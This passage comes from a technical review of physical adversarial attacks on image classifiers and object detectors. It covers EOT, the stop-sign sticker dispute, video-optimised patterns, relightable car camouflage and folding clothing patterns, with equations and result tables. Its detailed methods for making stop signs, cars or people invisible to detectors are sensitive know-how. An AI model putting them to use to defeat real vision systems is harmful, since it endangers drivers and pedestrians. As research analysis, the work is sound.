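An attack can work well on average and still fail in some views. In the four-pixel example with the original weights, suppose that the first view makes up 80% of the distribution and the second 20%. The average gradient becomes (2.2, −0.2, 2.2, −0.2), and its signs give the alternating pattern again. That pattern raises the score by 4.8ε on average, compared with 4ε for the uniform one, but it fails completely in the second view. An attacker who cares about the worst case should still choose the uniform pattern. The choice of distribution is therefore part of the attack, because EOT can produce a pattern that fails in a rare view in exchange for a small gain in a common one.

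The logarithm in the objective partly protects against patterns that work in most views but fail in a few. Suppose one pattern gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 in nine views out of ten and 0.0001 in the tenth, while another gives it 0.6 in all ten. The average logarithm is −0.93 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so the second scores higher under the objective used by Athalye and colleagues. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* writes the objective with the probability itself, which gives the first pattern the higher score, 0.89 to 0.6. Two attacks called EOT can therefore penalise a failing view quite differently.

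Wang and colleagues measured the gap between average and worst-case success on CIFAR-10. They tested each adversarial image in six versions: unchanged, flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, cropped, and with two kinds of brightness adjustment. When all six versions are weighted equally, their method is equivalent to EOT. On the first of their four networks, this attack had an average success rate of 85%, but it fooled the network on all six versions of only 56% of the images.

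If failures had occurred independently in each version, the second figure would have been about 38%. The failures must therefore cluster on images that are hard to attack in several versions. An attacker who can choose any object can thus do better than the average over all objects.

Their min-max method targets the worst case. After each change to the perturbation, it gives more weight to the transformations under which the attack is doing badly. An extra term keeps the weights from settling entirely on one transformation, which would make the search unstable. The share of images that fooled the network in all six versions rose by between 4 and 7 percentage points on each of the four networks. On the first network, it rose from 56% to 60%, and average success also rose slightly. The method still closed only a small part of the gap, and six known digital changes are a much easier test than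 a continuous range of camera positions.

### Outside the chosen distribution

EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and even inside it the success rates are measured, not proven, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* points out. A physical test always goes somewhat beyond the distribution, because no simulation exactly reproduces a camera, a printer and a room. Athalye and colleagues call their model of rendering and photography crude, but it was good enough for the turtle to fool the classifier in very different lighting.

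There is some evidence that patterns can also carry over to kinds of change that the attacker did not sample. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) considers an attacker who does not know what will happen to an image before it reaches the network. The attacker optimises over random combinations of changes to the image's colours, geometry and frequencies. The resulting perturbations worked under a variety of transformations that the optimisation had not included. It would be risky to assume the same for a large change of distance, since that removes detail from the picture.

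The search can also fail within the chosen distribution. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the budget may be too small or the distribution too wide. We can't tell from a failed search which of these is the cause, or whether a better optimiser would have found a solution. One object can therefore establish a "yes" to Lu and colleagues' question for a stated range, but a "no" would require a proof that no pattern exists or many failed attempts by strong methods.

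### Later view-invariant methods

Later researchers have used more accurate simulations and chosen their views more carefully. *VIPA* replaces the general-purpose renderer with one trained on the actual scene. The researchers photograph an object from 18 positions while a projector casts test patterns on it, then use the photographs to train the renderer to predict how any projected pattern will look from any position. They then optimise one projection over all 18 views and three classifiers at once. The loss is an average, but the algorithm takes another step towards fooling the classifiers whenever its confidence measure is too low for any combination of view and classifier.

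In an experiment with three scenes, targeted attacks were tested from 20 camera positions that the optimisation had not used. They succeeded 10% of the time when optimised for one view, 29% with 9 views and 51% with 18. For untargeted attacks, the success rate rose from 51% to 91%. The perceived colour difference grew by only about 12 to 14%, so in this case covering more views required a much smaller increase in the perturbation than in the four-pixel example. Success was still rising at 18 views, so the experiment did not find the limit of the approach.

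The targeted figures are more reliable than the untargeted ones. *VIPA* takes the label that each classifier gives most often across the clean views as the true one and counts any other label as an untargeted success, so some successes may be views to which the classifier would have given a different label even without the perturbation. The range of distances is also no wider than the turtle's. In the one scene for which *VIPA* lists the test positions, the camera was 0.63 to 0.75 m away, again a factor of about 1.2, although the horizontal angle reached 57 degrees.

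In *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition*, Green, Ergezer and Zeybey (2024) optimised a single noise pattern over many rendered views of 121 objects and tested it on held-out views. At their smallest perturbation budget, the average probability of the correct label on the new views fell from about 51% to 8%, compared with 26% for an ordinary iterative attack. However, they added the noise to the finished picture and not to the object's surface, so it stays in the same place in the frame when the camera moves, whereas paint on an object would turn, shrink and disappear from sight. In the notation used above, the network receives *t*(*x*) + δ instead of *t*(*x* + δ). The result shows that one perturbation can work on many pictures, which is different from surviving a change of view. Athalye and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments that perturbations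 made to work on many images do not automatically withstand transformations.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made more progress on distance in *Beyond the Patch*. They attacked a network that guides a robot gripper using a wrist camera. In simulation, the gripper was supposed to reach a can of soup, but the attack used the texture of a mustard bottle to draw it to the bottle instead. The gripper's starting distance from the bottle ranged from 25 to 80 cm, a factor of 3.2.

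Lee and colleagues expected optimising for near views to conflict with optimising for far ones. So they sampled mostly distant views at first to establish a coarse pattern, then gradually moved to closer ones to add detail. They compared this schedule with the reverse order and with sampling all distances equally throughout. The table shows how often the gripper went to the bottle.

| Starting distance | All distances equally | Far to near | Near to far |
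|---|---|---|---|
| 25–36 cm | 56.0% | 61.6% | 54.4% |
| 36–47 cm | 69.2% | 76.6% | 59.2% |
| 47–58 cm | 73.8% | 82.2% | 67.4% |
| 58–69 cm | 75.0% | 84.2% | 64.8% |
| 69–80 cm | 94.6% | 97.4% | 89.4% |
| Average | 73.7% | 80.4% | 67.0% |

The order of the views made a difference of 13 percentage points on average, although all three schedules were meant to cover the whole range. In the near-to-far schedule, the later distant views blurred the details that the earlier close views had produced. This is expected from the rendering equation, because a distant view pushes neighbouring points of the texture in the same direction.

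The attack also worked better when the gripper started further away, which may have given the pattern more time to steer it off course. The camera moved closer along with the gripper, so the figures don't show that the pattern itself was more effective at a distance.

The same study compared the bottle with a flat patch optimised in the same way. Within 10 degrees of the most favourable angle, the bottle drew the gripper in 78% of trials and the patch in 73%. Beyond 70 degrees, the bottle's rate fell to 34% and the patch's fell further, to 11%, because a flat surface seen from the side takes up very little of the picture.

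Lee and colleagues then tested printed cubes and cylinders on a real robot, with 30 trials for each object in each of two settings. The robot went to the adversarial object in 50 to 73% of trials, compared with 72 to 76% in simulation. In further tests under steady light, dim or bright, the rate was 47 to 57%. When an LED monitor cast changing light on the scene, the rate fell to 37% in one setting and 33% in the other, even though the optimisation had included random variations in lighting.

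## Fooling a detector throughout an approach

The printed turtle fooled a classifier, but a car needs a detector to find stop signs, and an attacker has to fool that detector in frame after frame as the car approaches and the sign grows larger in the image. Lu and colleagues failed to do this in July 2017. Within a year, three teams, including theirs, had built signs that a detector missed over at least part of an approach, though all of these signs carried patterns that a person could easily see.

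### What a detector adds to the attacker's task

YOLO v2 uses a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) explain in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. That makes 1,805 boxes per picture. To hide a stop sign from the detector, the attacker has to keep the stop-sign score of every box below the detection threshold, because a single box above it is enough for a detection.

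The boxes that matter change as the car moves, because each grid cell makes its own predictions and the sign passes through several cells. With the sign and camera from the earlier example, suppose the sign stands 3 m to one side of the camera's line of travel and the pictures are 1,000 pixels wide. As the distance falls from 30 m to 10 m, the sign triples in width and moves from 100 to 300 pixels off centre. Each grid column is about 53 pixels wide, so the sign crosses nearly four columns, and the pattern has to work in every cell it passes through. Eykholt and colleagues found that the views they had sampled for an earlier attack on classifiers were too limited for this, so they added changes of position, size and perspective.

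A detector also has to find its own box, and it does so imprecisely. A box commonly counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can therefore be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still count as correct. The pattern may sit in a different place within the box in every frame.

Faster R-CNN, the other detector in these studies, works in two stages. It first proposes regions that may contain an object, then labels each region and refines its box. Several proposals of different shapes and sizes may cover the same sign, and the attacker has to fool the second stage on all of them. Detectors of this kind also rescale each region's features before labelling it, which might disrupt an adversarial pattern.

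### The sticker dispute

Also in July 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, described black and white stickers that made a classifier label a real stop sign "Speed Limit 45". Their method resembles EOT, but they optimised over both simulated changes and real photographs of the sign from different distances, at different angles and in different light. They argued that simulation alone can miss physical effects. The stickers produced the chosen label in all of the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. On a second classifier, stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the car.

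The main classifier, LISA-CNN, is a small network that sorts American road signs into 17 kinds. Its input is only 32 by 32 pixels, so the researchers first cropped the sign out of each frame and resized it. With the camera from the earlier example, a stop sign is 150 pixels wide at 5 m and about 38 pixels wide at 20 m, but resizing makes it 32 pixels wide in both cases, so the classifier receives nearly the same picture.

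*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) made this objection in October. Lu's team ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the published photographs and on videos the sticker team had shared. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates because Lu's team thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

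They argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, and that a detector's less accurate boxes would restore it. A detector's predictions can also depend on the sign's surroundings, which the crop had removed. An attacker may also need to change fewer pixels to confuse the network when the picture is 32 by 32 pixels.

The reply did not establish whether detectors are harder to fool or whether these stickers failed to transfer. Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the stickers for their own small classifiers, and a perturbation made for one network often fails on another. A fair test would have to optimise a pattern against the detector itself. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, and the sticker paper had explicitly excluded detectors from its scope.

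In their reply, Lu and colleagues also explain why a view-robust pattern would be surprising. If a pattern remains adversarial over a range of distances and two angles of view, the network's mistakes vary smoothly with the viewpoint, much as its correct answers do. They asked how a network could organise its errors in this way. One possible answer is that training on many views of each object teaches the network to ignore the viewpoint even when it is wrong, but they thought it more likely that cropping had removed the changes of view. The printed turtle counts against cropping as a general explanation, because cropping an image cannot undo a rotation that turns a different side of a solid object towards the camera.

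The objection to cropping still applies to some recent work. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for positions where one or two plain stickers make LISA-CNN misclassify every tested sign, although the images are current ones from Street View. The physical test in *The Outline of Deception* also used cropped photographs, taken from 0.5 to 1.5 m away, so its success rates show little about an approach along a road.

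### Patterns optimised on video

In December 2017 Lu, Sibai and Fabry, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), answered their own challenge with an attack on Faster R-CNN. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five varied frames from each video. In every frame they marked the eight corners of the sign by hand, so that software could paint any pattern onto it with the right perspective and brightness. They then searched for the pattern 𝒯 that minimises

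$$\Phi(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \underset{b \,\in\, B_i(\mathcal{T})}{\text{mean}}\; \phi(b)$$

Here *N* is the number of training frames, *B<sub>i</sub>*(𝒯) is the set of boxes that the detector labels "stop sign" in frame *i* once the sign carries the pattern, and *φ*(*b*) is the stop-sign score of box *b*. The researchers tried minimising the highest score instead of the mean, but this worked slightly less well. At each of hundreds or thousands of steps, they computed the gradient in every frame, mapped it back onto the flat sign, averaged the results and changed each colour value by the smallest possible amount. This method is a form of EOT that uses views from real footage.

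The researchers optimised the pattern on 12 of the videos, used five to decide when to stop and kept five for testing. Splitting by video matters because frames from the same approach share a sign, a background and lighting. If they had split the frames at random, the test frames would have closely resembled the training frames, and a pattern that worked only on those approaches could have appeared view-robust.

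Their experiment with faces shows that success on the training frames can be misleading. They took 20 frames from each of five videos of one person's still face and used three videos for training, one for validation and one for testing. The table shows how often a face detector based on Faster R-CNN still found the face after the attack.

| Perturbation | Training frames | Validation frames | Test frames |
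|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 of 60 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Medium | 7 of 60 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Large | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The small perturbation hid the face in all 60 training frames but in only 4 of the 20 test frames. The large one worked almost as well on the test frames as on the training frames. Even when optimised on only nine frames, a large perturbation hid the face in all six held-out frames, so the size of the change seems to have mattered more than the number of views. However, the experiment covers only one face. The medium perturbation also did worse than the small one in training, which suggests that the search worked better in some runs than in others.

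Lu and colleagues made three patterns for stop signs. They stopped optimising two of them as soon as the detector failed on 90% of the validation frames. They optimised the third, which is much more extreme, for a large fixed number of steps. When they digitally added the two milder patterns to the test videos, Faster R-CNN found the sign in none of 25 frames for one pattern and in one of 25 for the other.

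These patterns also survived a loss of fine detail. Lu and colleagues halved the resolution of each picture and then scaled it back up, which removes the highest spatial frequencies. Afterwards, the detector again found the sign in all 10 pictures that had each been given their own small perturbation. With one of the multi-view patterns, detections rose only from 1 to 8 out of 110, and with the extreme pattern they stayed at 1 out of 40. A smoothing filter gave similar results. Lu and colleagues suspected that small and large perturbations fool the network by different mechanisms.

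The patterns worked much less well in print. The researchers attached each one to a real stop sign 30 inches (76 cm) wide and filmed it from a passing car, with an unaltered 20-inch sign nearby for comparison. Faster R-CNN found the signs with milder patterns in 121 of 185 frames and 86 of 201. It found the unaltered sign in 109 of 187 frames and 77 of 159 on the same drives, so the milder patterns had little overall effect. The extreme pattern was more effective. The detector found that sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the unaltered sign, even though the altered sign was larger and should have been easier to find.

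The results for the extreme sign depend heavily on distance:

| Distance | Extreme sign found | Unaltered sign found |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

The attack mostly failed once the car was close, and its success also depended on the background. In the near frames with trees behind the signs, the detector found the extreme sign in 8 of 18 frames and the unaltered one in all 18. Against the sky, it found the extreme sign in 48 of 51 frames, slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack worked best with a brightly printed version in front of trees, which the detector found in only 1 of 35 frames. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that poor contrast with the foliage might explain this success. If so, the pattern was partly ordinary camouflage, which would also make the sign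 harder for a person to see.

The milder signs also had some success that the totals don't show. In drives that included an unaltered sign for comparison, the detector found the milder signs in 13 of 51 frames at the far distance with trees behind, and the unaltered sign in 47 of 51. At medium distance it found the milder signs nearly every time. These results are the opposite of what Lu and colleagues had feared for their attack in July, when distance seemed to protect the detector. A nearby sign covers many more pixels, and their analysis of the results confirmed that it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby sign.

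### Two more attacks in 2018

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied EOT to Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*. At each step they placed the sign on a random background in a random position, let the detector propose regions, and pushed the label in every region towards the attacker's choice. The detector's rule for discarding overlapping proposals has no useful gradient, so the researchers treated the surviving proposals as fixed for that step. They changed only the red part of the sign so that a person could still read the white lettering.

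The experiment used three printed signs in a car park. A car approached each one from about 60 m away at 8 to 24 km/h, with a phone on the windscreen recording 24 frames a second. An unaltered stop sign stood next to the altered one, and the detector found it in every frame. The table shows the detector's results for the altered signs.

| Attacker's aim | Frames | "Stop sign" | Another label | Nothing found |
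|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is much stronger evidence than the December study provides. The altered signs escaped correct detection for nearly the whole approach, including the last few metres, and the unaltered sign rules out poor light or resolution as the cause. A targeted attack was harder to sustain, with the detector giving the label "person" in only 47% of frames and "sports ball" in 36%. However, the test covers one slow approach for each pattern, and consecutive frames are only about 15 cm apart on average, so the 1,217 frames provide far less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

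Chen and colleagues photographed each sign indoors from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away. The "person" and "sports ball" signs each avoided the label "stop sign" in 14 of the 15 photographs, and the untargeted sign did so in 11. All three failed at 60 degrees, the steepest angle tested. The researchers attributed this to leaving out that kind of distortion when they optimised the patterns. The untargeted sign also failed head-on at 7.6 m and 12 m, but it was never detected as a stop sign during its outdoor approach. Results from a single series of photographs can therefore be poor predictors of what happens on a drive.

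Eykholt and colleagues took up the challenge of detectors too. Their new attack on YOLO v2 minimises the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

$$J_d(x) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(s, b, \text{stop sign} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the picture of the altered sign in a scene, *s* is a grid cell and *b* is one of that cell's boxes. Once the largest probability is below the threshold, all the others are too. Unlike the attack that Lu and colleagues tried in July 2017, this one therefore doesn't target box coordinates or other kinds of object. It uses either a poster that covers the sign or two sticker bars. The figures below are the shares of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

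| Attack | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | – | – |

The stickers are notable because Lu and colleagues had tried to confine their patterns to part of a stop sign and succeeded only occasionally, mainly when the sign was far away. A local pattern could work with a better objective and a wider range of simulated views, at least against a different detector. However, Eykholt and colleagues report success only up to 30 feet (about 9 m), which a car at 30 km/h covers in just over a second. They left tests from moving vehicles for later.

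It is less clear how well these patterns work on other detectors. The poster made for YOLO v2 fooled Faster R-CNN equally well indoors but much less often outdoors. Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on their 15 indoor photographs of each sign. Six detected the untargeted sign in all 15 photographs and the seventh detected it in 12, but three of the seven missed the "person" sign in most photographs. In December 2017, YOLO still detected the stop sign in 185 of the 260 frames with digital patterns made for Faster R-CNN. A pattern can therefore withstand large changes of view and still depend on the network it was made for.

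### The price of a wider range

In all of these studies, patterns that worked from many views were easy to see. Lu and colleagues needed only a tiny change to hide a sign in a single picture, but they had to alter the sign drastically to hide it throughout a video. Adding a penalty for visible change made the pattern look different but no fainter.

Chen and colleagues compared the two ends of this trade-off. For each aim, they made a conspicuous pattern and a fainter one and photographed both from the same 15 indoor positions.

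| Attacker's aim | Conspicuous pattern | Fainter pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 87% | 13% |
| "Sports ball" | 40% | 27% |
| Any error | 73% | 53% |

The conspicuous patterns did better for every aim. Printing may explain part of the difference, because the researchers used a photo printer for the conspicuous signs and a different printer for the fainter ones. With 15 photographs per sign, the gaps in the last two rows are also only two or three photographs each. The gap for "person", 13 successes against 2, is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample.

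The perturbations probably have to be large for several reasons. Different views require conflicting changes, as in the four-pixel example. The camera must also be able to record the pattern from the far end of the range. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the field, gives this as a reason why attacks on detectors need large perturbations, and adds that any change stands out on a traffic sign because the sign is so plain. Lu and colleagues thought that the box-prediction step acts as a natural defence, so that the perturbations must be larger still. They had no matched test of a classifier and a detector, so their results cannot show how much box prediction adds.

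A faint pattern that works over a wide range of distances may still be possible. Each study reports only the smallest change its search could find, and Lu and colleagues expected that a better model of the viewing conditions might narrow the gap between digital and physical attacks. The projections in *VIPA* became only slightly more visible when the number of views rose from one to 18, although they targeted classifiers, not detectors, and covered a narrow range of distances.

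Because these attacks need a visible pattern, there is less practical reason to worry about them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls the original sticker signs "far from subtle" and points out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. The patterns' visibility matters less to what they reveal about a network. A person can still read the word on Chen and colleagues' signs, so the detector must be responding to something that a person discounts.

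### Designs for distance

An attacker can also design different parts of a pattern for different distances. Zhao and colleagues (2019) put a pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range, a design that *The Outline of Deception* credits with improving robustness to both distance and angle. If the inner pattern is a third as wide as the outer one, it covers as many pixels at 10 m as the outer one does at 30 m.

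The two parts cannot be entirely independent. From far away, the inner pattern shrinks to a few blurred patches of colour in the middle of the outer one, and the outer pattern has to work despite them. Up close, the outer pattern surrounds the inner one, and the detector may still propose a box around the whole object. The attacker would therefore have to optimise both together over the full range of distances. The far-to-near schedule of Lee and colleagues does something similar with a single texture by settling the coarse structure before the detail.

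A second method removes detail that distance would destroy. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* builds patches from small areas of uniform colour to hide a person from YOLO v2. During optimisation, an algorithm repeatedly groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and gives each group its average colour. The researchers worked out how the attacker's gradient passes through this grouping, so the search can adjust both the colours and the boundaries of the areas. When the picture shrinks, colours mix only along the edges of these areas.

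In a digital test, the researchers measured average precision, a score that rises when the detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms, and set it at 100 for unaltered pictures. A patch of random pixels lowered the score to 92.2, an older patch made without clusters to 25.0, and the two clustered patches to 22.2 and 16.3. Clustering a patch only after optimisation gave 30.6, so the benefit comes from accounting for the clusters during optimisation. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters did not work well, which limits how coarse the pattern can be.

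The physical test used life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities with the patches displayed on a screen, so that every patch appeared in the same position and light. The camera stood 2 to 9 m away. At most distances, the clustered patches lowered the detector's confidence more than the older patch did. But all the optimised patches tended to become less effective as the camera moved back, including those designed to resist this loss. The detector also became less confident with distance when the screen was blank, so the patches could not lower its score by as much.

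The size of the clusters may explain part of this. The better patch has 3,600 of them, equivalent to a 60 by 60 grid. On a patch 40 cm wide, each would measure about 0.7 cm. The camera from the earlier examples would record a cluster across roughly three pixels at 2 m, but at 9 m each pixel covers 0.9 cm, more than a whole cluster, so neighbouring clusters would blend together much as the pixels of an ordinary patch do. Larger clusters would stay distinct at greater distances, but fewer would fit on the patch, and the digital test suggests that below a certain number there is too little freedom to build an effective pattern.

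In less controlled tests with real people, both the clustered and the older patch hid the wearer only some of the time when the person moved, turned or stretched out their limbs. The patches were even less effective against detectors other than YOLO v2, which dates from 2016. Against the largest version of the newer YOLOv5, the better clustered patch lowered average precision only to 77.8, compared with 88.4 for random pixels. The researchers also tried the patches on other detectors in physical tests, but judged the results too poor to report.

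## Covering every side of an object and every kind of light

A stop sign is flat, and drivers see it mostly from the front. A camera may see a car or a pedestrian from any side, so a pattern that hides either one from a detector has to cover most of its surface. Researchers call such a pattern adversarial camouflage. Part of the pattern always faces away from the camera, light falls differently on each side, and clothing also changes shape as the wearer moves.

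### How light changes a painted pattern

The brightness of a point on a matt surface is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by its albedo, the share of that light it reflects. The attacker controls only the albedo. A cloud that dims a whole car evenly leaves the brightness ratios within the pattern unchanged.

Uneven light disrupts a pattern more. Suppose a pattern gives a car a pale door with an albedo of 0.6 and a dark roof with an albedo of 0.2. The roof is in full sun, and the door is in shade, where it gets 30% as much light. The camera then records 0.18 for the door and 0.20 for the roof, so the pale door looks slightly darker than the dark roof.

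Coloured light can also change the pattern itself. In white light, a red patch that reflects 80% of red light and 20% of green is about as bright as a green patch that does the opposite, and the two differ in colour. In orange light made of one unit of red and a quarter unit of green, the red patch reflects 0.85 units and the green one 0.40, so they now differ mainly in brightness. A glossy surface adds reflections that move with the camera and can cover part of the pattern with a white highlight.

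Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can, so many attacks include a non-printability score, a penalty for colours outside the printer's range. Yuan and Zhang varied the weight of this penalty from zero to five times their usual setting. Success at different distances and angles barely changed, which suggests that printable colours are enough for an effective patch. They tested the patches in computer reconstructions of real scenes and didn't print them, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the penalty helps in print.

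### From photographs to a texture

An attacker designs camouflage by applying EOT to an object's whole surface. The computer renders the object from random camera positions and under random lighting, then adjusts the texture to lower the detector's confidence.

The renderer should be differentiable, meaning it can also compute how each pixel would change if the texture changed. Early attacks on car detectors did not use such a renderer, according to *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026). One team trained a neural network to imitate its renderer, and another used a genetic algorithm to search for a texture by trial and error.

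Many later methods represent the car as a mesh, a shell of small flat polygons with a texture wrapped around it. Every camera view shows the same texture, which the attacker can print after optimising it. But the mesh and its surroundings usually come from a driving simulator such as CARLA, with simplified materials and lighting, so the pattern may not work on a real car.

3D Gaussian splatting starts from photographs of the real object instead. It represents the object as a large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs, and adjusts their positions, shapes, opacities and colours until the rendered pictures match the photographs. The colour of a pixel is

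$$C = \sum_{i} c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

Here the blobs are ordered from front to back, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the colour of blob *i* and *α<sub>i</sub>* is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets through the blobs in front. For a fixed view, the picture depends linearly on the colours, as in the rendering equation that Athalye and colleagues used for the turtle, so the gradient is easy to compute. Rendering is also fast, which matters because Lou and colleagues needed 20,000 steps with eight pictures each.

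An ordinary reconstruction doesn't separate paint from light. In the earlier example, it would store 0.18 as the colour of the shaded door, and the door would stay dark even if the sun moved. If the optimiser then raised that value to 0.40, real paint would need an albedo of 1.33 to look the same in that shade, which is impossible because no paint reflects more light than it receives.

In standard Gaussian splatting, each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction to reproduce highlights. An optimiser can therefore give the car one pattern for cameras on the left and another for cameras on the right. The attack then works in simulation, but no single coat of paint can reproduce it. Lou and colleagues found this inconsistency in their own earlier method, PGA.

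A relightable reconstruction solves both problems by storing the surface's properties separately from the light. In R-PGA, each blob has an albedo, a roughness, a metallic value and a normal, the direction in which the surface faces. The renderer combines these with the incoming light:

$$L_o(\omega_o, x) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o, x)\, L_i(\omega_i, x)\,(\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

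The left side is the light leaving point *x* towards the camera in direction *ω<sub>o</sub>*. The integral adds up light from every direction *ω<sub>i</sub>* in the hemisphere Ω above the surface. *L<sub>i</sub>* is the light arriving from that direction, and *f<sub>r</sub>* is the fraction that the material sends towards the camera. The last factor, which involves the normal *n*, reduces the contribution of light that arrives at a shallow angle. The optimiser changes only the albedo, which is the same for every camera, while the program switches between lighting environments.

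Lou and colleagues first tried to separate materials from light in the entire scene, but the reconstruction collapsed because too few photographs covered the edges. They now separate materials from light only when reconstructing the car, and use an image-translation network to adapt the background to the new light.

They also changed how the computer samples views. They had noticed that three earlier kinds of camouflage failed at similar combinations of angle and height, and attributed this to the car's shape and to the parts without camouflage. R-PGA divides the possible views and lighting conditions into bins and keeps a running difficulty score *s<sub>i</sub>* for each, based on how confidently the detector still finds the car there. It draws bin *i* with probability

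$$P(c_i) = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

A small τ would concentrate the search on the hardest bins, but Lou and colleagues set it to 1. If each score is a single picture's confidence, between 0 and 1, the hardest bin is then at most 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the easiest. They prove that this sampling minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, but the bound can be loose. With 100 bins, it can exceed the worst loss by 4.6, while a confidence can vary by at most 1. The method therefore favours difficult views but does not guarantee success in them.

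Simulated tests suggest that relighting matters most to the attack, which aims to lower detectors' average precision. Average precision over six detectors was 0.068 with the full method, 0.097 without the sampling of difficult views, 0.107 without the adapted backgrounds and 0.126 without the relightable reconstruction.

### A model car in three kinds of light

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues put printed camouflage on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They photographed it from all sides in strong, normal and low light, with the camera 20 to 50 cm away and angled down at 30 or 60 degrees. They took about 1,200 photographs for each method. The table gives the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector for which they had optimised R-PGA.

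| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| DTA (2022) | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.833 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| GCAC (2025) | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| GRAC (2025) | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 | 0.627 |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| R-PGA (2026) | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

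The unaltered car was easy to detect in all three kinds of light, so poor visibility doesn't explain the low detection scores. GCAC was slightly more effective than ACTIVE in normal light but almost useless in low light, which shows that testing in one light can be misleading. R-PGA was the most effective in every column, but its detection score also doubled from normal to low light.

The improvement over earlier work is smaller than Lou and colleagues suggest. They report that R-PGA gains 0.061 over RAUCA-E2E, which they call the best competitor. But ACTIVE, from 2023, did better than RAUCA-E2E, and R-PGA's gain over ACTIVE is only 0.044. They give no margin of error, and all the photographs show the same model car. They also left PGA, their version without relighting, out of the physical test, so the evidence that relighting helps comes only from simulation.

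At full scale, the camera distances correspond to 4.8 to 12 m, whereas Chen and colleagues started their drives towards a stop sign from about 60 m. From 12 m away, a camera looking down at 30 degrees is 6 m above the car, and one at 60 degrees is more than 10 m above it. Such views suit a camera on a pole or a low drone better than one in another vehicle. The printer's dots are also 24 times larger relative to the body than they would be on a real car, and there is hardly any air between the scale model and the camera.

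In simulation, Lou and colleagues' camouflage lowered average precision from 0.525 to 0.023 for YOLOv3, a detector released in 2018. Average precision fell less for two stronger detectors from around 2022, from 0.899 to 0.742 for DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 for GLIP. The most effective earlier camouflage had lowered those scores to 0.767 and 0.689, so the new method was only slightly more effective against them. Although the camouflage covered every side of the car in all these tests, most of its effect was specific to older detectors.

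### Clothing that folds

Unlike a car, a shirt stretches and folds. A fold hides a strip of the pattern and brings together parts that are normally far apart. To simulate this, an attacker can use a UV map, which matches each point on the garment to a point on a flat image. Each piece of the pattern then stays on the same piece of cloth whatever pose the body takes.

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to hide people from a detector on a drone. They optimised clothing patterns on recordings of people in motion, with cameras all round the person and between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal. The person's size in the picture varied by a factor of 1.5. A separate network estimated the brightness, colour and main direction of the light in each background, and the program lit the person to match.

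The table shows how often four detectors missed the person in digital tests. Yan and colleagues optimised each pattern on either Faster R-CNN or YOLOv8. The "best earlier" rows give the highest rate that any of four older methods reached on each detector, so the figures in a row may come from different patterns.

| Pattern and training detector | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
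| New, Faster R-CNN | 93.0% | 40.3% | 66.1% | 56.3% |
| Best earlier, Faster R-CNN | 43.3% | 17.7% | 47.8% | 12.2% |
| New, YOLOv8 | 53.7% | 24.6% | 66.9% | 13.6% |
| Best earlier, YOLOv8 | 52.0% | 35.9% | 58.4% | 21.9% |

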